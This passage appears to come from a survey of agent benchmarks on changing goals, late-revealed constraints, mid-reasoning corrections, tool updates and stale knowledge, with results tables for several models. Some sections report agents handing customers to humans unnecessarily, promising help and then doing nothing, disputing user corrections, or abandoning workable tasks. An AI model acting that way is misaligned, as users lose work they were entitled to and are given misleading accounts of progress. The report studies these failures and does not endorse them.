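The effect of giving requirements in stages depended on which one came last. Both models kept to the budget much more often when it came last. When another requirement came last, GPT-4o did 5 points worse than when it received everything at once, and Llama did about the same. With both models, more itineraries went over budget after the new requirement than came back within budget. The models seem to have focused on the newest requirement and checked the older ones less carefully.

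Oh and colleagues then tested conflicts between requirements. In 134 further requests, the user added an optional wish that the budget could not cover, such as eating a certain cuisine a number of times "if possible". The model should have given up the wish to stay within the budget, but GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59 per cent of cases and Llama in 62 per cent.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the models wrongly put new preferences ahead of firm limits. They may be right, but the same two models broke the budget in 53 and 55 per cent of cases after an ordinary new requirement that was not designed to create a conflict. Much of the overspending may therefore reflect poor budgeting in general, although the requests were different and the figures are not strictly comparable. Both models date from 2024, and neither experiment included corrections.

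### Customers who move on to another goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in which the customer's goal changes, for example from unlocking a bank card to disputing a payment. Of these tasks, 50 are in banking, 100 are for an airline and 165 are in retail. A language model plays the customer as one of five characters, with an ordered list of goals. It moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

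The researchers use four measures:

- Task success is a weighted average, with 45 per cent for correct actions, 30 per cent for proper conduct and 25 per cent for giving the customer the required information. An agent can therefore earn partial credit.
- Tool-use efficiency combines the share of calls that run successfully, weighted at 0.6, with the share that have valid inputs, weighted at 0.4.
- Redundancy is the share of calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or exceed two calls to the same tool in a batch.
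- Recovery time is the number of turns before the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. A change counts as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human.

All three main models scored above 95 per cent on tool-use efficiency in every field, so this measure hardly distinguishes between them. The table shows the other results on newly written tasks as percentages, and gives the recovery rate instead of recovery time.

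| Model | Field | Task success | Recovered | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Airline | 60 | 92 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Banking | 51 | 79 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | Retail | 51 | 88 | 89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Airline | 70 | 79 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Banking | 58 | 59 | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Retail | 62 | 92 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Airline | 41 | – | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking | 28 | 58 | 59 |
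| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retail | 51 | 54 | 66 |

These results are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and all three companies have since released much stronger ones. In the paper's best-known contrast, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of the airline changes and Gemini from 48.6 per cent. The table omits Gemini's figure because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers lacked the credits to assess those runs.

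Rana and colleagues' figures suggest that many of the failures occurred because some agents were quick to hand the customer to a human, though the researchers attribute them to agents noticing the new goal late. In retail, Gemini recovered from 54 per cent of the changes and handed the customer over in another 45 per cent, which leaves about 1 per cent in which it did neither. For the three models in the table, recoveries and handovers together cover at least 96 per cent of the changes in every group of runs with published figures, so these agents almost always noticed that the customer wanted something else.

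Handing a customer over is sometimes the right decision, but it counts against the agent. In a published banking run, the customer asked about limits on wire transfers, and GPT-4o, which had no tool for finding them, handed the customer over. An agent that promises to help with the new goal and then does nothing counts as having recovered. This may be one reason why GPT-4o recovered from 88 per cent of the changes in retail but scored only 51 per cent for task success.

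The models repeated many calls in the retail tasks, which is inefficient, but the goal changes may not have caused this. Rana and colleagues do not report results for the same tasks with a single fixed goal, so we don't know how often the models would have repeated calls anyway.

### Preferences that appear only when a plan breaks them

The simulated user in AdaPlanBench, released in June 2026, reveals its constraints only after the agent proposes a plan that violates them, so the agent can't discover them by asking. Liu and colleagues wrote constraints for 307 household tasks by asking several models for plans and then ruling out the tools in those plans, which usually blocks the obvious solutions. At medium difficulty, tasks average about 20 constraints on the available tools and 22 based on the user's preferences.

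A run ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break no new constraint but still break old ones. The final plan must also be feasible, plausible, effective and safe to count as accurate. The table shows results for seven of the ten models, including the average number of times per task that each model broke a constraint it had already been told about.

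| Model | Accuracy, % | Repeated tool violations | Repeated preference violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.5 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.3 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Across all ten models, about 18 per cent of runs ended early because the agent kept proposing plans that broke constraints the user had already stated. Failing to keep an earlier requirement is a different problem from failing to notice a change. Forgetting can't fully explain the low accuracy, though, because reminding models of the constraints at every turn barely improved it.

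When Liu and colleagues ran the tasks with only one kind of constraint, the models did worse with preferences than with missing tools. A likely reason is that a preference can rule out many tools at once. For example, the agent can still suggest a steamer or a hair dryer if there is no iron in the house, but it has to avoid all three if the user is uneasy about high heat.

The most accurate models also uncovered the most constraints per turn. GPT-5 averaged 1.2 tool constraints and 3.3 preferences per turn, compared with 0.6 and 1.9 for Qwen3-8B. Both counts had a correlation of about 0.9 with accuracy across the ten models. Liu and colleagues suggest that better models try a wider variety of plans after a rejection. Another possibility is that they write more detailed plans, which mention more tools and so break more constraints at once.

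AdaPlanBench reveals requirements late rather than changing them, and the agent writes plans without carrying them out, so a rejected plan only uses up a turn. The benchmark is good evidence about whether models keep track of a growing list of requirements, but it doesn't test whether they can repair a half-finished task.

### New information while a model is still reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user sends a correction before the model has finished. They released the study in October 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

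The researchers altered details of mathematics and programming problems, such as a number or a condition, and had a model start reasoning about the altered version. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through its reasoning, they inserted an update that restored the original problem, then let the model continue. GPT-5 drafted the alterations and updates, and the researchers checked every one.

Performance fell by up to 60 per cent when updates came late. The most common failure was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model disputes the update and continues with the original problem. In one programming task, the update changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model repeated the correction, noted that it contradicted the original problem, and went back and forth between the two without adopting the change.

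Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80 per cent of the errors after updates at the 30 per cent point to self-doubt, although OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models showed little of it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 44 of 50 cases.

The way the update arrived probably explains part of the problem. Wu and colleagues placed it inside the model's own reasoning, where a user's message doesn't normally appear. The models' instructions said that updates might come in this form, but a model could still mistake one for its own error. Adding a sentence in the model's voice saying that the update really came from the user eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder problems. Sending the update as an ordinary user message also worked better than inserting it without explanation. An agent that receives messages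 between actions may therefore show less self-doubt than these figures suggest.

Wu and colleagues also tested users who asked for a faster answer. Some models then stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, a failure the researchers call panic. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5 per cent of runs when the request came 30 per cent of the way through, but in only 4.6 per cent when it came at 90 per cent. The panic rate was higher for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, at 52.8 per cent compared with 30.7 per cent for the smaller model. When the researchers cut off the reasoning completely, models often continued it inside the answer. This "reasoning leakage" could make answers up to ten times as long as usual.

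These experiments require access to a model's unfinished reasoning, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't provide, so most of the results come from models with published weights, many of them small. In a substitute test, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote its reasoning as part of its answer and showed all three failures. But the researchers had turned off its normal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

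### When the instructions are reversed

In the experiments described so far, the change arrived as a message. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) changed the agent's goal without such a message. They used a simulated investment fund where the agent buys and sells shares according to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation.

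For 15 steps, the researchers used a system prompt instructing the agent to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. They then replaced that instruction with its opposite and ran the agent for another 10 steps. The earlier conversation stayed in the context without the old instruction. Throughout, the agent also received news and letters that pushed it away from its current goal.

The researchers measure departure from a goal with a drift score:

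drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B₁ − B₂) / B

B₁ is the money in shares that suit the goal, B₂ is the money in shares that suit the opposite goal, and B is the total budget. When the agent has invested its whole budget, drift is the fraction held in shares that suit the opposite goal. An agent counted as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged more than 0.8 over the last 10 steps. For a fully invested agent, this means holding an average of more than 80 per cent of the budget in low-emission shares.

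Agents almost always followed one goal completely. The GPT models and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched as soon as the prompt changed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

The agents that didn't switch may have missed the new instruction, or they may have seen it but given their earlier actions more weight. Menon and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In a published example, the standard version of Sonnet ranks shares by expected growth and never mentions emissions, which looks like a failure to notice. The reasoning version identified the mismatch between its holdings and its instructions, and wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". This was false, because its mandate until then had been profit, but it could not detect the error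 because the old instruction was gone.

Two other experiments suggest that earlier context strongly influences Qwen3. When the system prompt and the user's first message gave opposite goals, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, so it doesn't generally disregard system prompts. But when it took over from a weaker agent that had strayed from its goal, it often continued in the same direction, even though the system prompt had contained the correct goal all along. It may therefore copy the pattern of earlier actions without checking it against its instructions.

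The Gemini models did the reverse, mostly following the user when the two goals conflicted at the start but switching immediately when the system prompt changed. So whether an agent obeys the system prompt in a direct conflict is a poor predictor of whether it will notice that the prompt has changed.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the agent to state its current goal before each action. An agent that stated the old goal would have missed the change, while one that stated the new goal but kept buying for profit would have detected the change and still followed its old pattern.

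A related experiment by Menon and colleagues shows that an agent can state its new goal correctly and still not fully act on it. Agents had to minimise emissions until the fund reached a target and then switch to profit. Qwen3 correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective, but it kept its old low-emission shares because it had no explicit order to sell them, although its instructions required it to put the whole budget, including earlier investments, into the new goal. Like the agent that left the old starting point on the map, it changed its next action without correcting the results of earlier ones.

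### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users usually state a change more clearly than people do. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers follow a fixed list of goals and often announce the switch. In their published banking example, the customer asks for both services in the first message, so the supposed change is no surprise. The messages in InterruptBench are short and each one matters to the answer, whereas a real traveller might mention a new date in the middle of a complaint about the hotel. Liu and colleagues note that real preferences are often softer and vaguer than those in their study. Agents may therefore miss more changes in practice than they do in these tests.

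People can also make the task easier. A user who sees the wrong starting point on the map will probably repeat the correction, but the script sends no further message. InterruptBench may therefore count as failures some runs that a second message would have saved.

The model that writes the messages can also influence the results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for InterruptBench and scored highest. It may be the strongest of the six models, but it could also follow its own phrasing more easily. Researchers could check this by having another model rewrite the messages.

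Language models also judge many of the results. GPT-4o mini scores part of the agents' communication in AgentChangeBench, and in AdaPlanBench other models check every plan against all the constraints. Even a very accurate judge will make mistakes when it has so much to check. If it wrongly reported a violation for 1 per cent of constraints, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report in a plan with 41 constraints would be

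1 − 0.99⁴¹ ≈ 34 per cent

A false report doesn't fail the agent immediately, but it forces the agent to revise an already good plan. A missed violation lets a bad plan pass. Liu and colleagues used three judges to score the plans' quality and found that the scores agreed well with human ratings. InterruptBench avoids the problem by using fixed rules to check the answer, the web page or the state of the site.

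## Experiments in which the change happened before the task began

An agent may book a trip to Berlin in March and keep notes on how it did so. By November, when another traveller wants the same trip, the airline may have replaced its booking tool and the hotel may have closed. The agent's notes and general knowledge are then out of date before it starts on the new request, and nothing further changes while it works.

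These experiments test whether an agent checks its assumptions and whether it revises a procedure that used to work. An agent needs both abilities when something changes mid-task, but then it also has a half-finished task to deal with.

Tools probably disappear for good far more often between tasks than during them. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent. The researchers also tested 1,869 remote servers every week and found that 72.7 per cent worked in the first week but only 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. If the losses were spread evenly, about 3 per cent of the working servers disappeared each week, or roughly one in 5,500 each hour. An agent is therefore unlikely to lose a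 server permanently during an hour-long task, but a procedure it stored three months ago may well depend on a server that no longer exists.

### Requests that do not mention the change

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents look for recent events that nobody has mentioned. In one example, a user asks for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The Bayeux Tapestry Museum is an obvious stop, but it is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it even though the model could search the web. When the user asked whether the museum would be open, the same model found that it was closed.

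The main experiment used 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers wrote two kinds of question about each event. The direct question about the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book about flaws in early programming languages. An agent fails the indirect question if it recommends Hoare.

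An agent could also leave Hoare out by chance, so the researchers kept an indirect question for a given model only if the model recommended the person in all three of its answers with web search turned off. This works only partly, because a search may turn up other suitable names and push Hoare off the list without the agent learning that he has died. The scores may therefore overstate how often agents discovered the event.

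The table shows the percentage of correct answers about deaths when the models used their own company's search tool and a high reasoning setting. The last column gives the gap for departures from office.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect question | Gap, deaths | Gap, departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
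| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 17.4 |

The median gap for deaths was 27.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the maximum, but two of the six models had larger gaps. Opus 4.7 answered 96.5 per cent of the direct questions correctly but only 26.5 per cent of the indirect ones when run at a low reasoning setting with a search tool that the researchers gave every model.

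Most of these failures occurred because the agent did not search for the change. Phukan and colleagues examined the searches in 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In 13 of them, at least three quarters of the failures about deaths came from runs in which the agent either did not search or made only searches that could not have revealed the death. The instructions in these runs included the current date, the model's training cutoff, and a direction to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events.

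On indirect questions about deaths, Opus 4.7 made no searches 68 per cent of the time at the low reasoning setting and 23 per cent of the time at the high one. When it searched at least twice, it answered almost 80 per cent correctly at either setting, about as well as the other models. GPT-5.4's score rose from 35.5 per cent at the low setting to 94.5 per cent at the high one, where it made a median of 16 searches per question. Across the models, the gain from more reasoning almost equalled the drop in failures where the model had made no relevant search.

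Because the same event appears in both questions, this is much stronger evidence of a failure to notice than CostBench's silent price changes. Some of the gap may still reflect extra work, since a direct question requires one check, whereas an agent that recommends five people has to check all five and then check the replacement for anyone it removes.

In most cases, the gap was smaller for departures from office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change routinely. But by the rule for checking given earlier, the agent should consider what it would lose by being wrong as well as the chance of a change. Since an invitation to a dead person is useless, the chance of a change alone does not justify this habit.

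Every question concerns someone who has since died or left office and whom the model would otherwise have recommended. Such cases are rare in everyday use, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary recommendations are out of date.

### Tasks that become easier or harder between versions

The outdated knowledge is a fact in BlindToChange, but in Δτ-Bench it can be a way of working. Qiao and colleagues built 1,588 tasks in 42 fields, such as booking artists and servicing farm equipment, along with six successive versions of the tools for those tasks. They used 1,191 tasks for training and 397 for testing.

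Between versions, the researchers renamed, split or merged tools. They kept some old tools alongside the new ones and retired others. The second version, for example, adds 110 tools, modifies 176 and removes 161 of the 892 in the first. Some tool descriptions are incomplete or out of date. Every task can still be completed in every version.

A program computes two reference paths for each task and version, one with the fewest calls and one with the lowest total cost. A language model set the cost of each call on a scale from 1 to 10. The agent succeeds if it makes all the required changes to a database. Additional changes don't count against it, so an agent that books the right artist and accidentally another one can still succeed.

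For each task, the agent receives the score

S × min(W / A, 1)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, W is the length or cost of the reference path, and A is that of the agent's own path. Qiao and colleagues average this score over two groups of tasks. The improvement discovery rate covers tasks whose reference path has become shorter or cheaper since the previous version. The degradation adaptation rate covers tasks whose reference path has become longer or dearer.

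Suppose booking a hotel takes four tool calls in version 1. Version 2 adds a tool that combines two of them, so three calls are enough. Version 3 removes the combined tool and splits the payment step in two, so the task takes five.

| Version | Fewest calls | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Uses the new tool and succeeds in 3 calls | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Keeps its old routine and succeeds in 4 calls | 0.75 |
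| 3 | 5 | Calls the retired tool, recovers and succeeds in 6 calls | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5 | Calls the retired tool and gives up | 0 |

The version 2 scores count towards improvement discovery and the version 3 scores towards degradation adaptation.

Both rates mix reliability with efficiency. An agent that completes three out of ten hotel bookings in version 2, always with the new tool, has an improvement discovery rate of 30 per cent. So does an agent that completes four out of ten with its old routine, although it discovered nothing. Dividing each rate by the success rate on the same tasks would separate reliability from efficiency.

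Qiao and colleagues do make this division for the test as a whole. The last column below shows the result, the average efficiency of successful runs measured in calls.

| System | Success rate, % | Efficiency when successful, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 72.8 |
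| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 68.3 |

The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 42.3 per cent of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 had almost the same success rate, but DeepSeek took much longer routes. These figures don't measure degradation, because a model that has never seen the earlier versions has no old routine to replace.

In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often and worked more efficiently when the researchers gave it only the relevant tools from the current version. Adding the reference path produced no further improvement. The model's main difficulties were therefore choosing suitable tools that still worked and using them correctly, rather than putting the steps in order.

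### Agents with stored procedures

To test whether agents revise old routines, Qiao and colleagues used four existing methods that turn an agent's past runs into written instructions, usually called skills. The agent receives these skills during later tasks, and the methods can add to or revise them as the tools change. All four methods used DeepSeek-V3.2.

Every method helped with the first version of the tools, but the benefit was unreliable in later versions. In versions 3 and 5, an agent using one of the methods, AutoSkill, completed fewer tasks than an agent without skills. In version 3, agents using AutoSkill or another method, EvoSkill, scored 0 on tasks whose reference path had become longer, while the agent without skills scored 11.1 per cent.

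A score of exactly 0 means that the agents failed every task in this group. The stored procedures may have caused the failures, but the score also suggests that the group was small. If it contained nine tasks, for example, one efficient success would give 11.1 per cent, and the difference between the agents could easily be due to chance. The result is somewhat more credible because the agent without skills also had the highest degradation adaptation rates in version 5.

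Old procedures did not always reduce performance. The researchers tested the skill library of STEWARD, their own management system, by either leaving the version 1 library unchanged or rebuilding it for every new version. With GPT-5.5, agents completed 39.6 per cent of later tasks with the unchanged library and 39.0 per cent with the rebuilt ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 33.9 and 34.6 per cent. Much of what a procedure records, such as checking an artist's availability before making a booking, probably remains useful when the tools change.

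If an outdated procedure relies on a retired tool, the agent receives an error and learns that something is wrong. If someone has added a cheaper tool, the old procedure still works, so the agent gets no sign that it could do better. As with mid-task cost changes, the success rate doesn't show this loss, because the task succeeds with either tool.

A missed improvement matters more in a stored procedure because the agent pays for it every time. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a better route exists, which would save 1 unit per task, and looking for it costs 1 unit. In a single task, the expected saving is only 0.05 units, so looking isn't worthwhile. If the agent will use the procedure N more times, the condition becomes

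N × 0.05 × 1 > 1

and the search pays for itself once N is greater than 20. An agent can therefore reasonably ignore new tools while it books one trip, but not if it books the same trip every day.

### When tools are only added

Adding resources should be the mildest kind of change, since every old way of doing a task still works. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still lose the ability to do earlier tasks. They used 802 office and computing tasks and, in three to six stages, added tools, written procedures, or helper agents to which a lead agent could delegate work. They never removed anything, and the available resources stayed the same during each run.

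Each task first appears at the stage where all the resources it requires are available. The agent attempts it then and again at the final stage, with a larger collection. The backward-transfer score compares the two results:

B = Σ nᵢ (Fᵢ − Sᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks introduced at stage i, Sᵢ is the agent's success rate on those tasks at stage i, and Fᵢ is its success rate on them at the final stage. The sum leaves out tasks introduced at the final stage because they have no later result. A negative score means the agent did worse once it had more resources.

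Suppose 20 tasks appear at the first stage and 10 at the second. The agent solves 10 of the first group and 4 of the second when they appear, but 8 of the first and 5 of the second at the end. Its total falls from 14 to 13, a drop of 3.3 percentage points in its success rate across all 30 tasks, or 7.1 per cent of its original successes.

The worst published score is −34.7 per cent, for Codex with GPT-5 when the researchers added helper agents. Ke and colleagues call the score relative, so it presumably means that Codex lost about a third of its successes. It cannot be a fall in percentage points, because Codex passed only about 4 or 5 per cent of these tasks to begin with. There were roughly a hundred test tasks at most, so the loss is probably one or two tasks per run. The worst scores for added tools and written procedures were −5.3 and −4.0 per cent.

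The researchers investigated the cause of such losses in their other set of tasks, which covers office work. When an agent failed a task it had previously solved, it had usually stopped calling a helper it had used in the successful run. Distraction by irrelevant new helpers was not the main problem.

A larger collection of tools did not always lower the pass rate. On the office tasks, a GPT-5 agent passed 26.0 per cent with only the tools each task required and 30.2 per cent with the full collection available at that stage, perhaps because the extra tools gave it other ways to find information. But it used almost three times as many tokens with the full collection, so the pass rate alone would again have missed part of the effect.

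Ke and colleagues also tested agents that learned from earlier runs while the collection grew, and compared them with agents that had the final collection from the start. With helper agents, the growing collection lowered the pass rate from 20.3 to 18.5 per cent. With tools and written procedures, it raised the rate by about 1 point. These small differences give little reason to think that experience with a smaller collection seriously misleads an agent, at least when nothing in it becomes obsolete.

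### Rewritten tools and the case of the train tickets

In MCPEvol-Bench, additions did more damage. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 alter the code of 123 servers with 1,272 tools in several rounds, for example by adding a tool, removing one or rewriting a description. They then tested twelve models on 201 tasks. Another language model scored how well each agent fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

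| Model | Original tools | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7 per cent and Sonnet's by 14.4 per cent. Opus started from almost the same level, but its score fell by only 5.3 per cent. Llama's score hardly changed, probably because the model was already failing most of the tasks.

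Adding a tool lowered scores by an average of 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, but the researchers always moved its essential functions into another tool. When a server had undergone several kinds of change, they divided the effect equally among them, so the separate figures are rough.

In one example, a new tool description led an agent to abandon a call that would still have worked. The agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either city names or station codes, and with the original description the agent entered the names and got all the trains. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up one code for each city and found only the trains between those two stations. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5.

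Liu and colleagues tested agents that had no memory of the original tools, so the falling scores show that the altered tools were harder to use. The researchers present the drop as a failure to adapt, but it need not mean that the agents were sticking to an old routine.

Another experiment, with real servers, supports this reading. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions of the tools and 6.63 with older versions, the opposite of what we would expect if updates generally made tools harder to use. A more likely explanation is that the researchers wrote the tasks for the current versions and discarded any that could not be solved with them, so other versions fit the tasks less well.

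### What a half-finished task would add

Agents often fail to check whether their information is still current, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to mid-task changes. An agent that doesn't check whether a museum has closed since its training may not check whether a fare has risen since step two either. But a mid-task change could be easier or harder to notice. The agent has the old fare in its context, so it can compare it with a new search result. However, it may also trust that fare more than something it learned in training, because the fare is only a few minutes old.

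The findings on replanning apply less well to changes in the middle of a task, because an agent that starts after the change has no earlier results to sort through and no bookings to cancel. These experiments therefore probably underestimate how much harm the same change would do mid-task.

Researchers could measure the difference by changing the tools before the first call in some runs and halfway through in others. Δτ-Bench already has most of what they would need, including several versions of the tools and a program that computes the best path for each. They would still have to switch versions during a run and calculate the best way to finish from the point the agent had reached.

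## What happens when agents are given the help they lack

A low score after a change doesn't show which ability the agent lacked. Researchers can investigate this by supplying one ability and running the task again. For example, if the traveller's agent overlooks a fare rise, researchers can tell it that the fare has gone up. If the agent then finds a cheaper flight, it could replan and had only failed to notice the change.

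The results are harder to interpret when an agent lacks two abilities. Suppose an agent notices a fare rise 30 per cent of the time and, when it does, finds the best new plan 50 per cent of the time. It succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent of cases. Telling it about every fare rise increases its success rate to 50 per cent. Giving it a perfect planner instead increases the rate to only 30 per cent, even though its planning was poor. With both kinds of help, it would always succeed. A small gain from one kind of help therefore doesn't prove that the agent already had that ability.

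Help can also give an agent more than the researchers intend. For example, the message "the flight search is down, so use the other one" both identifies the fault and recommends a response. An agent that receives it after failing also gets a second attempt, so a fair test needs a comparison in which the agent gets the second attempt without the information.

### An explanation of the fault

Tian and colleagues made this comparison with five models on 200 tasks with unreliable tools. When an agent failed a task, they let it try again with either a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools, or ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt but no explanation.

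The explanation raised the models' scores by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 Mini failed 103 of the 200 tasks at first. It then completed 71 of those with the explanation and 7 with the extra rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.5 per cent with the explanation and 53.5 per cent with the extra rounds.

With the explanation, the five models recovered roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had lost to the faults. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. The evidence for this is good, because the tools were equally unreliable in both conditions and more time alone helped little.

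The size of the difference is less certain. The instructions for filling in a tool's inputs mention fields and formats that a hint may require, so some hints probably included part of the repair. The instructions also allowed agents without a hint to retry a failed tool only once, so an agent that obeyed them would have abandoned a tool that would have worked on the third call.

The experiment also doesn't separate noticing a fault from diagnosing it, because the explanation did both for the agents. Researchers could separate them by telling some agents that one of their results was unreliable, but not which one or why.

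### A general warning

Zhu and colleagues gave agents less specific help in ToolMaze. Before each task, they warned the agents that tools might fail or return unexpected data, but left them to find any fault themselves. They told the agents to check that every result made sense, to remember that other combinations of tools might do the same job, and to stop and report the problem if no approach worked.

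The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed across the four kinds of fault.

| Model | Without warning | With warning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 42.0 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.4 | 46.3 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.1 | 40.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.9 | 23.9 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.6 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
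| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.0 | 21.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16.9 | 19.3 | 2.4 |

Every model gained, but MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-35B gained so little that chance could explain much of their improvement. Each model had two sets of fault-free runs, apparently with the same instructions, and Qwen3.5-35B's scores differed by 3.5 points between the two sets.

Sonnet's gains depended on the type of fault. With temporary errors, its success rate rose from 49 to 75.5 per cent, almost the 77 per cent it achieved when every tool worked. It could evidently already recover from these errors and only needed a prompt to do so. With wrong data, its success rate rose from about 6 per cent to 28 per cent for temporary faults and 25 per cent for permanent ones. Even an agent told to check its results misses most of these faults or fails to deal with them.

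The warning also tests whether agents had kept working on impossible tasks because their instructions told them to complete everything. On tasks with only one path, Gemini's success rate after a permanent error rose from 9 to 60 per cent once it had permission to stop, and GPT-5.5's recovery rate rose from about 19 to 86 per cent. The original instructions probably explain many of these two models' failures. Sonnet's success rate rose only from 6 to 21 per cent, so it usually failed to stop even with permission.

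But GPT-5.5 may have become too willing to stop. On tasks where the agent could switch to another sequence of tools, its recovery rate after permanent errors fell from 11 to 5 per cent, and its success rate after temporary errors fell from 74 to 64 per cent. The researchers seem to have used the warning only in runs with faults, so we don't know how often it would make an agent reject good data or abandon a task that was going well.

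### Reminders and feedback

In AdaPlanBench, Liu and colleagues tested whether agents failed because they forgot earlier constraints. At every turn, they added a list of all the constraints the user had already revealed. The share of runs that ended with a plan meeting every constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested.

We would expect reminders to raise a weak planner's accuracy only slightly. Without them, Qwen3-32B produced valid plans for 80.1 per cent of tasks, but only 17.9 per cent of its final plans were also good enough to count as accurate. About 22 per cent of its valid plans therefore passed the quality test. If reminders led to ten more valid plans per hundred tasks, and these passed at the same rate, accuracy would rise by about 2 points.

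For GPT-5, about 76 per cent of valid plans passed, so ten more valid plans per hundred cases would raise its pass rate by nearly 8 percentage points. But it already produced a valid plan in almost 90 per cent of cases, which leaves little room for reminders to help. The models with the most to gain from better memory were often the least able to turn a valid plan into a good one.

Liu and colleagues also gave agents feedback on plans that met every constraint but were of poor quality. They told the agent which quality criteria the plan had failed, such as whether it would accomplish the task, and allowed up to six revisions. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the valid-plan rate fell by roughly 40 per cent for two open-weight models and 20 per cent for two commercial ones.

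Liu and colleagues suggest that the models focused on the latest criticism and neglected older constraints. This fits the results of Oh and colleagues, whose models often exceeded a traveller's budget after receiving another requirement. But some of the violations may not have been due to forgetting. Suppose a model learns that its plan for a wrinkled suit won't work and proposes a hair dryer instead. The model has neglected a known constraint if the user has already objected to high heat, but it could not have known about the constraint if the user hasn't mentioned heat yet. The published valid-plan rate counts both cases the same way.

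### Why the explanation helped more than the reminders

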